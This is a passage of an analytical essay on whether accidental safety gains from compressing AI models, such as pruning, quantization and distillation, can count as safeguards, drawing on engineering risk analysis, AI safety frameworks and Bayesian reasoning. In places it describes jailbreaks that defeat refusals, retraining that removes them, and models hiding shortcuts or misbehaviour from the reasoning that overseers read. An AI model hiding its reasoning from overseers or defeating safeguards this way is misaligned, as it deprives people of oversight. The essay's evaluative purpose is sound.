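The fuel-storage guidance applies the same limit to alarms that don't meet the standard. A company can't claim a probability of failure below 0.1 for them, even if one component is much more reliable, because an operator must also notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act in time. Claiming a lower figure requires a formal assessment that includes these human steps. Even then, the guidance advises against claiming the second of the standard's four safety levels, which starts at one failure in 100, for any function that relies on an operator's response.

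A similar cap for AI would limit the damage from a false claim, but it would rarely expose one, because accidental gains are usually much smaller than a factor of ten. The binarized image classifier seemed to cut the share of attacked images that fooled the network from almost 100% to 22%, a factor of about 4.5. That claim would have fallen under the cap, even though a better attack showed no real reduction.

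The rules about causes are more useful here. If a control loop's own failure starts an accident, that loop can't also count as a safeguard against it. Compression lowered safety scores in 63 of the 91 comparisons counted earlier, so a laboratory that wants to list it among a model's protections should also list it among the possible causes of harm.

LOPA can also account for favourable circumstances that are not layers. AIChE's overview of conditional modifiers describes a small building where instruments use nitrogen, which can suffocate people if it leaks. A fan runs continuously, but only to control the temperature. Not every leak would make the air dangerous, so the analyst may estimate the fraction that would and multiply the leak frequency by it. If leaks occur once in ten years and one in five is large enough to be dangerous, a dangerous leak occurs once in 50 years.

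This fraction is called a conditional modifier. It makes the estimate more realistic without crediting the building with a nitrogen safeguard, but it holds only while the building stays unchanged. Suppose the fan helps to clear leaks, and an engineer replaces it with a cooling unit that recirculates the indoor air. The new unit meets the specification, which mentions only temperature, but more leaks become dangerous. An engineer who changes a model's 4-bit format to save memory can remove an accidental gain in the same way.

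### Help that engineers may not count

In aviation, equipment can improve safety without being counted in a safety calculation. When a pilot abandons a take-off, the wheel brakes slow the aircraft, as do engines that can reverse their thrust. US certification rules require a manufacturer to leave reverse thrust out when calculating the stopping distance on a dry runway, so any slowing it provides is extra margin. The manufacturer may include it for a wet runway, but only if using it is safe and reliable, gives consistent results and needs no exceptional skill.

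Reverse thrust is meant to slow the aircraft, but nuclear engineers have had to decide whether to rely on a benefit that is only a by-product. When a pipe breaks in a reactor, steam raises the pressure inside the containment building, and this pressure helps push water into the emergency cooling pumps. In 1970, US regulators issued guidance that designers should assume no such rise in pressure, so the pumps had to work without it.

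The reason is that the containment building and the cooling system are meant to be independent barriers against a release of radioactive material. If the cooling pumps need the pressure inside the building, a hole in the building can both release radioactive material and stop the cooling. Regulators later allowed some plants to count part of the pressure, though their own advisory committee urged restraint. The cooling at those plants now depends on a lucky effect.

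Under a US nuclear rule from 2004, an operator may sort equipment by how much it contributes to safety as well as by its original label. If equipment without a safety label turns out to be important for safety, the operator must make sure that it performs as the risk analysis assumes. This resembles approving a new use for an old medicine, except that the extra duty falls on the operator for as long as the equipment is in use.

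### What independence is worth

Suppose an AI system has two safety layers that each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get through (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail on the same attempts, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through, ten times as many.

Most real cases lie in between. If *r* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, the share that gets through both is

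0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the leak, to 1.9%. At 0.5 it is 5.5%.

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because some attackers are better than others. In an invented example, nine out of ten attempts are crude and one is skilled. Each layer stops 99% of the crude attempts but only 9% of the skilled ones.

| | Share of attempts | Gets past one layer | Gets past both |
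|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attempts | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Skilled attempts | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All attempts | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each layer on its own stops 90% of attempts, and for any given kind of attempt the two layers fail independently. Yet 8.3% of attempts get through both, more than eight times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall failure rates. Two safeguards could have this problem even if they come from different companies and run on different machines.

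A laboratory can avoid multiplying the two layers' failure rates by running both layers on the same attempts. If 100 of 1,000 attempts get past the first layer, the tester counts how many of those 100 the second one stops. If the second layer stops 90% of attempts on its own, stopping 90 of the 100 would be consistent with the layers failing independently, while stopping only 20 would mean that the second layer mostly fails when the first does. But a good first layer leaves few cases for testing the second. To show with 95% confidence that the second layer stops at least 90% of what reaches it, the tester needs to see it stop 29 in a row. That takes about 290 attempts if the first layer lets through 10%, and about 2,900 if it lets through 1%.

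Where nobody can measure the overlap, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* cautiously allows no credit for a colleague's check of a worker's task if the analyst is in doubt. It describes four levels of dependence between the worker and the checker. At the worst level, there is no reason to expect the checker to notice a mistake that the worker missed. At the second-worst, the checker could find the right answer alone but shares a common link with the worker or is likely to make the same error. A filter built from the same base model as the chatbot it guards seems to belong at this second level until a test shows otherwise.

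The guidance also warns that workers who know about a checker may take less care. An accidental gain could have the same effect on a lab. If the team that trains a model to refuse harmful requests expects compression to add a few points later, it may stop improving the training sooner.

### Can compression and refusal training be independent?

Compression may change how often a model fails to stop harmful requests, but it doesn't add a second layer of defense, because the compressed model still reads each request once and gives one answer. The right way to count a safety gain is therefore to measure the failure rate again after compression.

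Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before compression and 95% after it, and an outside filter independently stops 90% of the harmful answers. After compression, harmful answers reach users for 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, of harmful requests. If a team used the new refusal rate and also listed compression as a separate layer that halves failures, it would count the same improvement twice and get 0.25%.

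The gain and the refusal training could still be independent in a looser sense, if an attack that defeats the training left the gain intact. This seems unlikely for most gains in refusal. When Kaya forced a 4-bit Llama model to begin every reply by agreeing, nearly all of its apparent advantage disappeared. The same attack defeated both the trained refusals and the accidental ones.

A prompt that gets round a model's refusals can't supply a skill the model has lost, so refusals and lost ability can be nearly independent protections against an attacker who has only a chat window, even though both depend on the same weights. But an attacker who has the weights and can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals and teach the skill in one run, which can make the two protections closely linked.

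A laboratory can check whether a compressed model's safety gain comes from refusals by testing both the original and compressed versions with an attack known to defeat refusals. Suppose the attack succeeds on 80% of requests to the uncompressed model. If it also succeeds on about 80% of requests to the compressed one, the gain probably came from refusals. If it succeeds on only 40%, the tester has to find out whether the cause is a missing skill, general damage or an attack that no longer fits the model.

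The engineers' demand for a complete list of parts is harder to meet. Under the fuel-storage guidance, an alarm consists of a sensor, a signal, an operator and a device that stops the flow, and an analyst has to show that none of these belongs to another layer of protection. Nobody can list the parts of a gain that comes from one pattern of rounding errors. Until someone finds the mechanism, it is cautious to assume that the gain shares all its parts with the refusal training.

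### What AI standards require

The main AI standards describe safeguards as measures that developers put in place for a purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers implement to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. A side effect of quantization doesn't fit this definition, though it could once a developer decides to rely on it.

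The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they cover, and then lists the safeguards in a plan. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which keep users from getting harmful behaviour, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. The developer would list an accidental gain as a system safeguard and would need to add a maintenance safeguard for it, such as a rule against changing the compression method without repeating the test.

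The developer then gathers evidence. The institute accepts results from fixed test sets, attacks by human experts and automated attacks, and it recommends that outsiders either collect the evidence or review it. It also recommends regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was sufficient at release. Finally, the developer has to explain why the evidence and the plan for reassessment are enough. An accidental gain can qualify under these steps if it meets the same standard as a deliberate safeguard.

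Such a justification can take the form of a safety case, in which each claim rests on evidence or on further claims. The institute introduced a worked example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where a hypothetical developer hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get round them. The developer then uses a numerical model to estimate from that effort how many would-be attackers give up, and so how much harm the safeguards prevent.

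This approach suits accidental gains well because extra effort deters attackers whether or not anyone planned the gain. It also shows how small the benefit may be. In an invented case, 60 of 100 would-be attackers persist if a jailbreak takes a day, and 55 persist if it takes two. A compressed model that doubles the effort would then reduce the number of persistent attackers by only about 8%.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to use mitigations that are robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well the mitigations work. If something undermines their reasons for calling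 a model's risk acceptable, they must update the report on that model.

A safety gain known only from a static test would not meet the European standard, because nobody has tested it under adversarial pressure. The fine-tuning requirement is even harder to meet when users can download or retrain the model, because further training can remove refusals that no test prompt could break.

Company frameworks have similar requirements. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case, including an assessment of how robust the mitigations are, before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a report on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The two company frameworks, the European code and the institute's principles all lack a separate rule for unintended protection.

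These frameworks also differ in what happens when the evidence falls short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's policy. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Either way, a company without a fixed stopping rule depends more on judgement, so it has fewer checks to stop a release when its risk assessment wrongly counts a feature as a safeguard.

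### When the protection is a lack of ability

Unplanned protection already matters in at least one company's risk assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR in October, and their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

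Nobody at Anthropic designed these capability limits as a protection. They are like accidental gains from compression in that way, although they come from how far the technology has advanced. They are fairly effective, since a model that can't carry out a long, covert attack won't succeed at one. They also work even if monitoring fails, which makes them less dependent on other safeguards than most accidental gains are.

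Auditing a model's capabilities is harder, because the model might hide them. Anthropic's first claim in the misalignment section of its report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, it lists that those capabilities could be stronger than it believes, or could change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

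Also, no one maintains the protection. An engineer at a fuel depot has to keep the shut-off working, whereas an AI company's researchers work to make models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

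A claim that a model is safe because it lacks an ability should state when it stops applying. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report came close to this by applying its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope. For a compressed model that seems unable to perform a dangerous task, a laboratory could specify the model, the tools it may use and how much further training would invalidate the claim.

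An outside review is also limited by the reviewer's access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing. For the November review, METR also received extensive non-public data, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

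Designed safeguards need the same scrutiny. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. That safeguard had a purpose and people responsible for it. If an accidental gain disappeared and no one was assigned to watch it, the loss could go unnoticed for longer.

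### The criteria applied to three cases

The table applies these criteria to the pruned chatbots of Hasan and colleagues, the binarized image classifiers that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked, and the students that Lee and colleagues distilled from random weights after unlearning. The distilled students meet them best, largely because Lee and colleagues tested what began as a side effect of distillation as a safeguard. They stated the hazard in advance and trained the models to see whether the lost capability came back.

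| Criterion | Light pruning | Binarized classifier | Distillation after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the hazard | Partly: harmful requests in ten jailbreak templates | Yes: slightly altered images | Yes: relearning a removed capability |
| Works against that hazard | Probably for those templates, with no overall gain on plain requests to newer models | No | Yes in small artificial tasks, only partly in a larger model |
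| Survives an attack aimed at it | Unknown: the optimized attack used only ten prompts | No: accuracy fell to almost zero | Mostly, against retraining at several learning rates |
| Independent of other protections | No: it changes the model's own refusals | No: it seems to have weakened adversarial training | Partly: it survives a prompt that defeats refusals, but it needs effective unlearning first |
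| Open to audit | Yes: the models and method are public | Yes: an audit exposed the false gain | Yes, but each check requires retraining the model |
| Holds after further changes | Not at 30% sparsity, and untested after fine-tuning | No gain to preserve | Untested after quantization, and each new student needs its own test |

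## Is an accidental gain worth less than a designed one?

An accidental gain deserves less trust than a designed one at first, especially when the only evidence is a static test. Where the gain came from matters little once several strong, independent attacks have failed.

Nobody seems to have debated this question for compressed models. The closest debate is in the philosophy of science, over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which is called accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the arguments. A designed safeguard resembles a prediction because its developers say what it will do before they test it, while an accidental gain is closer to accommodation because it is explained only after it has been measured.

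### The case for judging only the evidence

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress mainly "the ignorant vulgar", and in 1921 John Maynard Keynes called their special value "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons to believe it, and that those reasons, rather than the timing, strengthen the hypothesis. An engineer who builds a filter against jailbreaks normally has some reason to expect it to work. On Keynes's view, we should trust pruning as much as the filter if we have an equally well-supported explanation of why pruning helps.

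The philosopher Colin Howson showed that data can support a claim even when the claim was derived entirely from that data. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and 900 draws are black. The draws are both the source of the conclusion that about 90% of the tickets are black and good evidence for it. Likewise, if a compressed model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from real use, its true refusal rate on such requests is probably between 88% and 92%, whether or not anyone intended it. But this result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a new jailbreak, because the requests it was sampled from didn't include one.

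Accidental gains can even have an advantage over designed ones, because an engineer who prunes a model only for speed has not adjusted anything to a refusal test. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober warn that a theory adjusted too closely to noisy data will predict new data badly, and developers can make the same mistake with a defence. For example, the inventors of the protective prompt RPO optimized it on existing attacks, and new attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past it.

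Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends another advantage, which is that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data that they later built a theory to explain than data that they needed to confirm a prediction. A team that wanted a smaller model likewise has less at stake in the refusal score than a team that has spent a year on a safeguard. Vandenbroucke makes a similar argument about unanticipated drug effects.

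These advantages disappear when people look for the gain, for example by trying ten levels of pruning and keeping the one with the most refusals.

### The case for treating origin as evidence

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) examines the view that evidence supports a theory less if it was known before anyone proposed the theory. In Maher's best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss.

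The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one person in a billion could reliably predict tosses, someone with 99 correct predictions would almost certainly be such a person. Their success is evidence that their method works, and so a reason to trust their next prediction.

A team whose safeguard works as specified has shown some understanding of the problem that a team surprised by a gain has not, so it is more likely to be right about attacks it has not tried. But a single static test shows very little. If half of all false gains would pass the test, passing it is about as strong as evidence as correctly predicting one coin toss.

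Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. In this version, both people's forecasts seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. Similarly, if refusals rose steadily with compression in many models, through a known mechanism that other researchers could check, it would matter little that nobody had planned the gain.

People also tend to find accidental gains by measuring many things and reporting the best result. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to correlate by chance. Mayo argues that a hypothesis picked this way has not passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

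A laboratory that checks 20 independent safety measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false gain, has a 64% chance of finding at least one. This is a reason to distrust gains found by searching many measures, whether they were accidental or designed. It applies to a designer who tries 20 measures and reports one, but not to an accidental gain on the one measure that a laboratory had planned to check.

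Usually, nobody has specified which threat an accidental gain should protect against, and nobody is responsible for maintaining it. This does not make the measured improvement less real, but it makes it harder to tell which attacks the gain covers and how long it will last.

Some researchers give by-products less credit for a different reason. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, object when developers present general improvements in capability as progress in safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise argues that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default. This is a sensible way to assign credit for research, but not to estimate risk. If a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it is more capable, its users are safer even if safety research didn't contribute.

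### How Bayes' rule combines the two positions

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a gain is real after it passes a test. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the gain is real divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (share of real gains that pass / share of false gains that pass)

Whether a gain was designed or accidental affects the odds that it is real before testing, and the quality of the test determines how much the result should change those odds. Howson similarly attributes the apparent advantage of prediction to unequal prior probabilities.

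In an invented example, 10% of reported accidental gains are real. A static test passes 90% of the real ones and 50% of the false ones. Of 1,000 reported gains, 90 real and 450 false ones pass, so a gain that passes has a 90/540, or 17%, chance of being real. An adaptive test on those 540 then passes 90% of the real gains and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real and 45 false, so a gain that passes both tests has an 81/126, or 64%, chance of being real.

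The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities and adds a second adaptive test of the same quality, assuming that the tests' errors are independent.

| Before testing | After the static test | After one adaptive test as well | After two adaptive tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| 10% | 17% | 64% | 94% |
| 30% | 44% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 64% | 94% | 99% |
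| 80% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Suppose an accidental gain starts at 10% and a designed one at 50%. The difference grows from 40 points before testing to 48 after the static test, then shrinks to 30 after one adaptive test and 5 after two. In this example, the accidental gain needs exactly one more adaptive test than the designed one to reach the same percentage.

The second adaptive test helps this much only if it can catch false gains that the first one missed. Running the same attack program again would mostly repeat the first result, and the probability would stay near 64%.

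Whether a defence was designed or accidental can also affect how easily a false gain passes the static test. If designers keep adjusting a defence until it passes, perhaps 90% of their false defences will pass, the same rate as real ones. Passing is then no evidence that the gain is real, so a designed defence with a 50% chance of being real before the test still has a 50% chance afterwards.

A starting probability of 50% may also be generous. Only two of the nine image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues examined (22%) did not rely on spoiled gradients, which is close to the 17% for the accidental gain after its static test. Nine old defences are too few to set a figure for language models, but they are a good reason not to trust a safeguard just because someone designed it.

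### Does an unproven gain cost nothing to keep?

Keeping an accidental safety gain can have drawbacks that the safety score doesn't measure. Still, if a laboratory is going to compress a model anyway to save money, any extra refusals of harmful requests seem to be a bonus, and it would be odd to reject a cheaper model because it might also be safer.

An accidental safety gain can come with more refusals of harmless requests. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that making an assistant more harmless can make it less helpful. Even a small increase in unnecessary refusals affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. If compression raises refusals by 5 percentage points for harmful requests and by half a point for harmless ones, the model refuses 50 more harmful requests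 and 4,995 more harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile for requests about weapons but not for mildly rude jokes.

A false gain can also enter a risk assessment without anyone deciding to rely on it. This happens if the assessment uses the compressed model's overall attack success rate, which already includes the gain. Outside reviewers who see only the finished assessment, as Jurkovic and colleagues did when they reviewed Anthropic's, cannot rerun the test that produced the number.

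A lower risk estimate may encourage a laboratory to release a more powerful system. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) compares this danger to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves the climber's grip, so the fall comes later and from higher up. The argument holds only if failure is inevitable and later failures are worse, and neither condition is certain for most AI systems. Unlike the chalk, a false safety gain gives no protection, but it can still encourage a laboratory to take more risk.

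The remaining cost is less effort elsewhere. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show how this can happen even when nobody is careless. A developer builds a general AI system with safety level *a*, and a specialist company adapts it and raises its safety to *b*. Safer products earn more, and each company pays for the safety it adds:

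developer's profit = *s* × *r* × *b* − *c* × *a*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b* − *d* × (*b* − *a*)²

Here *r* is the revenue for each unit of safety, *s* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c* and *d* set the companies' costs. If *r* is 2, *s* is one half, and *c* and *d* are both 1, each company does best by adding 0.5 units of safety, so the product's safety is 1.0 and the developer earns 0.75.

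Suppose a law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist still makes a small profit, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements for both companies can avoid this fall in safety.

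If a safety team eased off in the same way because of a compression gain, and the gain turned out to be false, nobody would have done the missing work. That could be worse than the outcome in the model, where the law forces the specialist to do most of it.

### Does extra protection make people less careful?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one is better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards, which covered features such as seat belts, had no overall effect, arguing that drivers in safer cars would drive more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a paper on HIV prevention, reports that later research proved his results wrong.

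The broader idea has some support. A 2006 review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road-safety research centre, found that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the benefits of safety measures, both in studies of individual road users and in accident figures. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet could not protect them from anything in it.

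Most studies of actual cycling don't support risk compensation. Of 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour published by 2018, 18 found no support for it, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one study in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not, and another that found no effect on speed.

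Even when people compensate, they may give up only part of the protection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* (2023) makes this point about COVID-19 and distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, a stronger theory in which people adjust their behaviour to return to a preferred level of perceived risk.

Offsetting part of a safety gain by relaxing other safeguards is harmless only if the gain is real. Suppose compression appears to cut a model's attack success rate from 20% to 10%, and the safety team then relaxes other safeguards enough to raise the rate by a fifth. The rate ends at 12% if the gain is real, which is still better than before, but at 24% if it is not.

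*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by James Hedlund, who concluded that whether compensation happens depends on whether people notice the measure, think it affects them, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. All four conditions could apply at an AI laboratory. Engineers see the safety scores, may believe them, have deadlines to meet and can choose how much further testing to do. But this is an inference from studies of road users and laboratory volunteers, none of which observed AI developers.

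Developers may also cut corners even when nothing has falsely reassured them about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development at every level of personal risk because it was faster and paid better. In a real race, developers may therefore use a doubtful safety gain mostly as an excuse for a decision that competition had already made attractive.

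### How a side effect becomes a designed safeguard

A laboratory has to find out what causes an accidental gain before it can turn that gain into a safeguard. The James Lind Library notes that in medicine, suspected side effects that are striking and frequent often prove real, while many other suspicions rest on much weaker evidence. In compression, a large effect is less reassuring, because some of the largest gains came from a broken attack or a model that had stopped giving valid answers.

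The laboratory should therefore check whether the safety measure simply follows general ability. Ren and colleagues did this across dozens of models. They combined each model's ability test results into one score, weighted to best capture the differences between models, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety test. For MT-Bench, which some developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% between ability tests.

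Compression usually reduces ability. If abler models tend to score worse on a safety test, a compressed model may score better only because it has become less able. A gain is harder to explain by lost ability if abler models tend to score better on the test. The correlation between ability and safety scores across different models may not hold for compressed versions of one model, so checking it can raise or lower suspicion about a gain but can't prove what caused it.

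The next step is to change only the suspected cause. Lee and colleagues came close to this with two distilled students that differed only in their starting weights. Their UNDO method then let developers adjust the side effect on purpose.

Once the laboratory knows the cause of an accidental gain, it can aim for the same effect deliberately. Suppose it finds that one pattern of rounding makes a model more likely to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. It could train that behaviour into the uncompressed model and check that it survives several compression methods. Engineers could then change the file format without first checking whether the change would remove a safeguard.

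Making the gain a goal also removes its main advantage, which was that nobody had tuned it to the test. The laboratory therefore needs new test requests and attacks that it did not use in training. Otherwise it may repeat what happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned fewer shortcuts without taking fewer.

The laboratory then writes a specification. For the rounding example, the specification might require the model to refuse at least 95% of a defined class of harmful requests, and at most 1% of similar harmless ones, in every format the company releases. It would also state how much access, time and computing power the attacker has, and name the person who must act if a later version fails.

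Written reasoning is a useful side effect partway through this process. Developers wanted models to reason step by step because it improved their answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that it also makes the models easier to oversee, and recommends measuring both the safety gain and any loss in performance on realistic tasks. Researchers have since built CoTControl, a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that is good at this could keep signs of misbehaviour out of the text its overseers read. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the test than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.
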